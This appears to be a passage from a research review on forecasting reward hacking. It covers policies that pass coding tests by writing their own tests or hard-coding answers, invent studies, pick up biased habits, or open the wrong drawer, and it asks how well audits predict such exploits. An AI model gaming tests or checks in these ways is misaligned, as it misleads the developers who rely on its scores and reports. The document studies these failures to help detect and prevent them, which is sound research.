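The programming tasks used no learned reward model, and each had one of two known loopholes. In one, the policy could write its own tests, and in the other it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. A detector labelled each exploit, and a full set of tests identified correct solutions. To apply the method to invented trials, a forecaster would need to know beforehand to look for them and have a detector that could find them. An exploit that nobody had listed would be labelled "neither" or, worse, counted as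 a correct answer.

### Exploits too rare to sample

All of these forecasts use the exploit's starting frequency, which is hard to measure when the exploit is rare. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate it with importance sampling. Suppose a policy starts its reasoning with a certain phrase in one of every 100,000 responses, and exploits the tests half of the time when it does. With ordinary sampling, a forecaster would need about 200,000 responses to find one such exploit. The forecaster can instead supply the phrase, observe that half of the completions are exploits, and multiply that fraction by the phrase's probability of 1/100,000.

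The openings must be ones the policy would plausibly write. EleutherAI trained a copy of the policy on exploits without any reasoning, had the copy reason about the same problems, and used the first few words of that reasoning as openings. With five-word openings, 4.1% of completions were exploits, compared with 0.5% for openings by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The policy was also far more likely to write the copy's openings than Claude's.

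The researchers then fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model on examples of exploits and compared the estimates with the actual frequencies at successive checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Estimated frequency | Measured frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 100,000, and the last isn't a possible frequency. Under the formula for the optimal policy with β = 0.2, misjudging the starting odds by a factor of 100,000 has the same effect as misjudging an exploit's reward advantage by 2.3 points.

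The early estimates failed because the openings led towards deliberate cheating, while the policy usually exploited the tests in other ways. Most early exploits looked accidental. At checkpoint 15, the reasoning before 62.5% of the exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". Invented trials may well begin in the same way, as fluent guesses with no reasoning about whether the trial exists. If so, an opening such as "I could make up a study" would not reproduce how the policy usually invents them.

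The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, it ranked exploit types that later became common above those that didn't in at least 90% of comparisons. EleutherAI warns that this test was easy because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. Measuring a trend requires checkpoints from a run that has already begun, so the method could at best give an early warning during training.

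### Rehearsing the run

A developer can also have the policy report its own exploits in a trial run. The prompt tells the policy to look for unintended ways of scoring well, to write "CHEAT" and an explanation whenever it finds one, and then to use the exploit. The developer trains the policy with this prompt, searches the responses for the label, and checks which exploits are real. After fixing the reward, the developer starts the real run with an ordinary prompt.

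A rehearsal can reveal exploits that nobody had thought of, each with a description. A rehearsal requires a training run, though prompting without training may find some of the same exploits. The only evidence so far is one informal success in one environment.

The method probably works best for exploits that require planning, such as rewriting a test. A policy can flatter a user or add a plausible figure without reasoning about the reward, and then it has nothing to label. It may also fail to mention habits it had before the rehearsal. The accidental exploits in EleutherAI's experiment suggest that the method could miss many exploits, at least early in training.

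The prompt also changes how often the policy tries each exploit. Suppose it raises the frequency of invented trials from one in a million to 5%. With a 1-point lead and β = 0.2, the optimal policy after the rehearsal invents a trial in 89% of answers, while the optimal policy under the ordinary prompt does so in 0.015%. The rehearsal would correctly show that invented trials earn reward but greatly overstate the risk in the real run.

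It could also understate a risk. Prime Intellect told some policies that they were free to optimise for any scoring pattern, but didn't ask them to label what they found. With this permission, the 1-billion-parameter model took up the secret word sooner, at step 51 instead of 64. A 3-billion-parameter model took up the word at step 66 under the ordinary prompt, but with permission it had not done so by step 100, when the run ended.

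## How forecasts have fared against trained policies

Developers routinely measure a reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it scores the better response higher, and expect a more accurate reward model to train a better policy. Researchers have more evidence on this simple forecast than on forecasts of particular exploits, and the results are mixed.

### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

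Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For every combination they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold reward, and computed

(gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy) / (gain in gold score from optimising against the gold reward).

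The ratio is 1 when the proxy works as well as the gold reward, 0 when optimisation achieves nothing, and negative when it makes the policy worse.

The rank correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also report Kendall's coefficient, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. Its values of 0.66 and 0.47 mean that the more accurate reward model had the better outcome in about 83% of comparisons for best-of-N and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% by chance. They call the link weak and note that reward models with similar accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality.

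They also looked for test sets that would forecast better. Sampling the test responses from the policy's own starting model didn't reliably help. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-N and rose to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the responses mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of one very good and one middling response, probably because a policy well into training writes mostly good responses. Matching the subject was of limited help. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics under best-of-N but only 0.15 under PPO, possibly because what a policy learns on one subject affects its answers on others.

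A newer benchmark hasn't improved the forecast much. *RewardBench 2* (2025) lists six reward models that closely matched the policy in base model and training prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from 59.9 to 68.7, but after PPO the policies' results on downstream tests ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. Two reward models that both scored 60.0 led to policies whose results differed by 0.6 points, two thirds of that range. Reward models without this match did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N but did worse in PPO.

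Other results are even less favourable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among leading reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with performance after RLHF. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy. According to *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025) found that accuracy on a fixed test set is an imperfect predictor.

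These findings can be reconciled by looking at how the reward models differed. Those that Wen and colleagues trained differed mainly in the amount of random noise in their training labels, which accuracy measures well. Leading reward models have similar accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. Two of them could each be right on 90% of pairs, one with scattered errors and the other with every error in favour of invented trials. A policy trained against the second would be much more likely to learn a bad habit, and the accuracy figure would not show which habit.

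### A habit that the probe seemed to rule out

A bias probe can identify the habit a policy will pick up, but its forecast can also be wrong even when its measurements are correct. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a starting policy whose better answers shared an irrelevant habit. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model so that, when a prompt contained "can you", roughly half of its answers were helpful and mentioned "AI", while the rest were poor and didn't mention it.

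In their first experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's rankings of the policy's answers. In 41% of the resulting pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. A keyword probe then clearly showed that the policy could gain reward by mentioning "AI". Among pairs of answers with similar content, the reward model scored the one that mentioned "AI" higher 77% of the time, although GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one that didn't. PPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%.

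The second experiment used four public reward models that had not learned from this policy. In the same probe, all four scored answers without the word "AI" higher, so a forecaster would have expected optimisation to leave the habit unchanged or reduce it. But best-of-N selected answers with the word more often as N grew. Among the policy's own answers, those that mentioned "AI" scored higher on average because they were better answers.

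As with the habits that spread without a scoring error, optimisation favours whatever accompanies a high score, even an attribute that itself lowers the score slightly. Suppose a reward model deducts 0.3 points for an invented trial, but the policy invents trials mainly in its most thorough answers, which are otherwise 1 point better, so these answers still lead by 0.7 points. With β = 0.2, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies their odds by exp(3.5), about 33, and a starting share of 2% grows to 40%. A counterfactual pair would correctly show that the invented trial lowers the score, but the plain average over the starting policy's responses better predicts how often the trained policy will invent trials.

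Strictly speaking, the four public reward models were not exploited, because they correctly preferred the better answers. A developer would still care about the result if the habit were harmful. In further experiments, Hahm and colleagues did train the reward models on the policy's own answers. They tied quality to nine other habits, such as promoting a brand or claiming that one sex is superior, and best-of-N amplified all nine.

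The researchers deliberately created the link between habit and quality, and when they removed it, best-of-N no longer amplified the word. It's unclear how often such links arise in ordinary starting policies. The test with public reward models also used only best-of-N, so it doesn't show what PPO would have done.

They then trained reward models on the original biased preferences and used them to train two policies that had no such link. PPO raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 10% to 21% for one policy and from 11% to 15% for the other, measured at the checkpoint with the best answers. With the original policy, the same preference data had raised the share to 100%. A forecaster who knew only that the reward model favoured the word could not have predicted this difference.

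### The wrong drawer

An audit can also miss an exploit by averaging over dissimilar failures. Luo and colleagues studied Robometer, a reward model that takes eight video frames of a robot and estimates the probability that the robot carried out its instruction. In a simulated task, the robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The starting policy succeeded in 17% of attempts. In another 14% it opened the upper drawer instead, which the researchers call a wrong-object failure.

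Robometer seemed reliable, because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. However, most failures were easy to recognise. It ranked successes above the 352 other failures 91.4% of the time, but above the 72 wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is the weighted average

(352 × 91.4% + 72 × 53.9%) / 424 = 85.0%,

in which the easy failures dominate.

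PPO training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training against the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points, and the rate of wrong-object failures barely changed. A developer who checked only Robometer's accuracy and the rising success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures. These failures also increased on a physical robot, from 8% to 24% of attempts.

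Luo and colleagues explain this with the condition that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy. Under weak optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common when its average score exceeds that of the behaviours it can replace. Wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 for successes, but the average over all attempts was 0.32. Both could therefore become more common by replacing low-scoring attempts.

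The researchers can check the condition before training by sampling attempts from the starting policy, labeling each one, scoring them all and comparing the average scores across labels. This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. They applied the check to nine combinations of task and reward, and they say they made seven of the predictions before training.

| Task and reward | Predicted change in wrong-object failures | Rate before and after training |
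|---|---|---|
| Drawer, a second reward model (RoboReward-8B) | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's published training recipe | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer with re-rendered frames | No rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, target cube in first position | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target cube in second position | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, target in first position, two decoy colours | No rise | 18% → 0% |
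| Stacking, target in first position, re-rendered frames | No rise | 20% → 0% |

In the stacking task, the robot had to place a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. For the re-rendered frames, a program returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place before Robometer scored them, so moving the wrong object earned no reward. The small rise in the third row matched the rise under the simulator's own measure, so Luo and colleagues count that forecast as correct.

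All seven predictions held. A rise occurred in three of the cases, so making the same prediction for every case would have been right at most four times. Still, the seven cases come from only two tasks, and in two of the cases the researchers had modified the reward to remove the problem.

The check also depends on a judgement about which attempts a failure replaces. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all attempts. In the stacking task, they compared them only with correct stacks, because the starting policy picked a cube by its position and so stacked one cube instead of the other. If they had used all attempts there too, the check would probably have predicted a rise in every placement, since most attempts stacked nothing and scored low.

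Another set of experiments compared the size of predicted and measured changes. Over 26 settings, the exponential formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures. That figure overstates how well the formula forecasts, because the researchers chose β to match the reward that each trained policy had reached. A simpler predictor that doesn't need this information is how far wrong-object failures score above the average. In the drawer settings that used Robometer, this predictor had a correlation of 0.80 with the outcome, while Robometer's accuracy at separating successes from wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10. An audit of the right failure can therefore forecast poorly if it compares that failure only with successes.

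Like the simulations by Deng and colleagues, this check works only for a failure chosen in advance. To check for invented trials, somebody would have to look up the trials mentioned in a few hundred of the starting policy's answers.

### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Repairing a reward model also involves a forecast, because the developer expects the policy to drop one bad habit without acquiring another. Lamparth and colleagues tested a common repair, a penalty for length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had found the preference for triple spacing. The modified reward was

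reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four runs for each value.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a response | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

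The penalty shortened responses as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the repair a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the damage.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When one way to gain reward is removed, training still pushes the policy toward high reward, so the policy shifts to another feature that correlates with high scores. The experiment supports the outcome more firmly than this mechanism. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while expressed confidence rose by only 0.04, so some of the loss may come directly from brevity, for example because the policy stopped writing out steps that helped it find the answer.

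In hindsight, the result was partly predictable from an audit by Fein and colleagues, which had found that this reward model gives lower scores to hedged answers. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is also about nine tokens long, so at λ = 8 the length penalty subtracts another 0.7 points. But based on the audit, the policy should also have become more confident without the penalty, and it didn't. This is only a tentative example of a policy failing to learn a bias, because stated confidence may not be quite the same behaviour as hedging.

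A second warning, that a length penalty might encourage sycophancy, was also misleading. In the training runs, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave sycophantic answers. The warning was based on a difference in response length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a dispute in which other readers thought them at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt.

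### Why an audit can't certify a repair

Lamparth and colleagues sort the possible results of a repair by what happens to the optimised policy.

| | Other biases stay the same | Another bias shifts |
|---|---|---|
| True quality rises | Successful repair | Improvement with a side effect |
| True quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If true quality stays the same, a shift in another bias still counts as substitution. Without such a shift, the repair made no difference to the measured outcomes.

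They prove that no score computed on a fixed audit distribution can separate the four results in the table, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. Suppose an audit set for the tea question contains three kinds of answer.

| Kind of answer | Score before the repair | Score after the repair | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With an invented trial | 1 | 1 | −1 |

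With β = 0.25, a 1-point lead multiplies the odds of an answer by 55. If half of a starting policy's answers are padded and half are careful, optimisation makes 98% of them padded before the repair and 98% careful after it. If half are padded and half contain an invented trial, optimisation again makes 98% padded before the repair, but after it 98% contain an invented trial. The repair succeeds in the first case and does harm in the second, yet every entry in the table is the same for both, as is any accuracy, correlation or average that an auditor could compute from it.

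The published proof uses normally distributed features and four starting policies, one for each result, but it works in the same way. Only the starting policy changes, while the audit set, the reward model before and after repair, the true quality and β stay fixed. Testing for more biases on the same audit set therefore doesn't solve the problem. The auditor in the example can see that the reward model overrates invented trials, but not whether the policy will write them.

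The theorem does not rule out forecasts that use samples from the starting policy. In the example, a few dozen answers from each policy would show which kind of answer was likely to replace the padded ones, and the check by Luo and colleagues uses the same information. Such forecasts become harder when training moves the policy far from where it started. Estimating the behaviour of a policy K nats away by reweighting samples from the starting policy takes roughly exp(K) samples, or about 7 for 2 nats and 22,000 for 10.

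Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in scale, even with a fixed starting policy. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. A 1-point lead becomes a 2-point lead, and at β = 0.25 the factor of 55 becomes almost 3,000. A repair usually changes the spread of the scores because it removes part of what made them vary. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the scale before and after the repair.

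### Testing on the optimised policy's own responses

Their main recommendation is to optimise against the reward model before and after the repair and examine the responses. They prove that this test is enough to tell the four results apart. The proof is short because the results are defined by changes in true quality and in other biases, and the test measures exactly those changes. To run it, a developer needs a trusted measure of quality and a list of biases to track. The test can't detect a shift to a bias that isn't on the list, or a change that leaves the average of a listed bias unchanged.

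The responses can come from best-of-N sampling or a short training run, so the test doesn't require the full run. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting policies from different model families. The test is closer to a small trial than to a forecast from the reward model alone, and it may miss behavior that appears only after long training.

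They used best-of-N to re-test two published repairs on five reward models. One repair, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the trend. On a set of general prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. That correlation pools answers to different prompts, but best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher after the repair. For three of them, the link between length and score was stronger than before the repair, regardless of direction. On these prompts, the quality of the selected answers fell in two cases and rose in two others. In one case, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

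The second repair, from the audit by Fein and colleagues, removes a bias direction from the reward model's activations. It still improved true quality for four of the five reward models. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so they were retesting their own method.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on repairing such biases. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, counting re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Twelve showed it rising but didn't track whether another bias had replaced the repaired one, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimised policy's responses. Evidence of successful repair is therefore scarce, but the survey doesn't establish how many repairs failed.

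### Policies trained on repaired reward models

Bukharin and colleagues used adversarial search to repair a reward model and then trained policies against it. They added about 1,000 of their attack responses to the preference data as rejected examples and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, they could train a policy for two to three times as many steps before its quality declined, though the best quality it reached improved only slightly. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark score gave little indication of how much more stable training had become.

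Policies trained in the ordinary way rarely wrote the kind of responses the search found, so the repair's benefit doesn't show that the search correctly forecast what policies would exploit. The repair may have helped by making the reward model give lower scores to unfamiliar text in general. Results from RRM, a competing method that adds answers borrowed from unrelated prompts to the preference data, fit this explanation. Those answers are not a plausible forecast of what a policy will learn to write, yet Bukharin and colleagues found RRM to be a strong competitor, though its training was less stable than their own method's. Adding many more than 1,000 attack responses made the final policy worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks.

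REFORM, which searches with a policy trained on reversed labels, had more modest results. Pathmanathan and Huang generated failures for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model fitted best, and retrained the model with them added. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and could easily be due to chance. Policies optimised against the repaired model with best-of-N, PPO or DPO were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful, as judged by Gemini.

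This is weak evidence about exploits. REFORM's repairs included good responses that had scored too low, which aren't exploits. The PPO runs also used early stopping, so they may have ended before the policy could exploit the original reward model.

In both works, better policies show that the search found useful training data. To confirm a forecast, researchers would need to count a specific failure, such as text without punctuation, in policies trained against the original reward model. They would then repair only that failure in the reward model, train new policies against it, and check whether the failure became less common than after a repair of the same size aimed at something else.

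### Hits and misses

The table sorts the main cases by what the evidence suggested and what the policy then did.

| Evidence from the reward model | What optimisation did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted and learned** | | |
| Wrong-object failures outscored what they could replace in three settings | They became more common in all three | Luo and colleagues |
| A reward model trained on the policy's answers favoured "AI" | The word spread to every answer | Hahm and colleagues |
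| **Predicted but not learned** | | |
| Attacks found high scores for garbled or repetitive text | Ordinary training seldom produced text as bad | Bukharin and colleagues |
| Skywork-V2-8B gave hedged answers lower scores | Confidence didn't rise without a length penalty | Lamparth and colleagues |
| **Learned but missed** | | |
| Four public reward models disfavoured "AI" in matched pairs | Best-of-N selected more answers with the word | Hahm and colleagues |
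| Robometer separated successes from failures well overall | The robot opened the wrong drawer more often | Luo and colleagues |
| A penalty removed the reward for length | The policy became more confident and less accurate | Lamparth and colleagues |

Only the first row reports forecasts that researchers say they made before training. The others are reconstructions of what a forecaster could have concluded from the evidence, which is easier to get right once the outcome is known. Luo and colleagues also made four correct predictions that a failure would not spread. These are not in the table, but they matter just as much to a developer deciding whether a reward model is safe to use.

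The rows can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Surprising failures make better papers than expected ones, so the last group is probably overrepresented. The middle group is the hardest to fill, because researchers have little reason to report an exploit they expected but didn't find. Some entries there might move to the first group if the policy were trained for longer.

No published study appears to have listed the exploits predicted from a learned reward model, trained a language model against that reward model, and then checked the list against what the language model learned. Luo and colleagues tested a single type of failure, in robots. Wang and colleagues forecast measurable features such as formatting, and Naboulsi's preregistered prediction about fabricated citations didn't come from examining a reward model. Without such a check, nobody can say what share of the exploits predicted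 from a reward model appear in the trained policy, or what share of the policy's exploits a forecaster would have predicted.
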